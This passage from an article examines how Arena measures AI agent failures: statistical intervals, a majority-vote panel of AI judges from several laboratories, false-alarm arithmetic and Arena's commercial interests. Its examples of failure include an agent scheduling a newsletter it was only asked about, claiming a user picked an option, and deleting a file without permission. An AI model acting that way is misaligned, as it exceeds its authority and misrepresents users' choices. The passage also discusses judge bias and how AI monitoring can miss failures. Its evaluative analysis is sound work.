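If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 3,300. A model that failed in 2% of them would have a 95% interval for its failure rate of roughly 1.5% to 2.5%. Pairwise votes could not be used to estimate that rate, no matter how many were collected.

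The interval accounts only for chance variation in which sessions Arena sampled, and the judges' errors may be larger. At first, Arena relied on users' objections to detect failures, so it could miss a failure that nobody noticed. Arena changed the method on 17 November, according to Releasebot. AI judges from several laboratories now read each sampled session in full, including the agent's commands and their results, and Arena records a failure only if a majority of them agree.

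Arena also wrote more detailed rules for doubtful cases. If a user asks whether a newsletter is scheduled and the agent schedules it, the agent has acted without authority. If a user is given two options and replies only "continue", the agent can't claim that the user chose the first.

Under the new method, most models had higher failure rates, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. This is reassuring for someone comparing the reliability of agents, but less so for someone who needs a failure rate below 1%, because the measured rate depends on the rules and the judges as well as on the agent.

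False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of sessions, and the panel catches 90% of those failures but also flags 1% of the sessions without a failure. The measured failure rate is then about 1.9%, and more than half of the flagged sessions had no failure.

A majority vote can't correct errors that most of the judges share, but using judges from several laboratories should limit the influence of a judge that favours its own company's models. The announcement doesn't report how often the panel agrees with people who have read the same sessions. Without that figure, the failure rates are better for comparing agents than for certifying them.

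### Arena's commercial interest

The companies that Arena ranks are also its customers. Arena's commercial service lets AI laboratories test unreleased models on Arena's users, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. In January 2026, Arena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026). It introduced the Alignment Index together with the news that it had raised another $200 million, at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

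Four days later, Arena released a new version of Max, a product that passes each job to a suitable model, and advertised its performance on Agent Arena. Arena now sells a system and uses its own leaderboard to show that system's quality.

None of this is evidence that Arena has altered a score. Its business depends on people trusting the rankings, so it has a strong reason not to manipulate them. But it chooses the signals, their weights and the rules for the AI judges, and different reasonable choices can favour different customers. For example, giving equal weight to praise and completed tasks helps an agent that is pleasant to work with.

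The agent measures are also harder for outsiders to check than the vote rankings. To decide whether an agent deleted a file without permission, a reviewer needs to see the whole session, which may contain the user's private documents.
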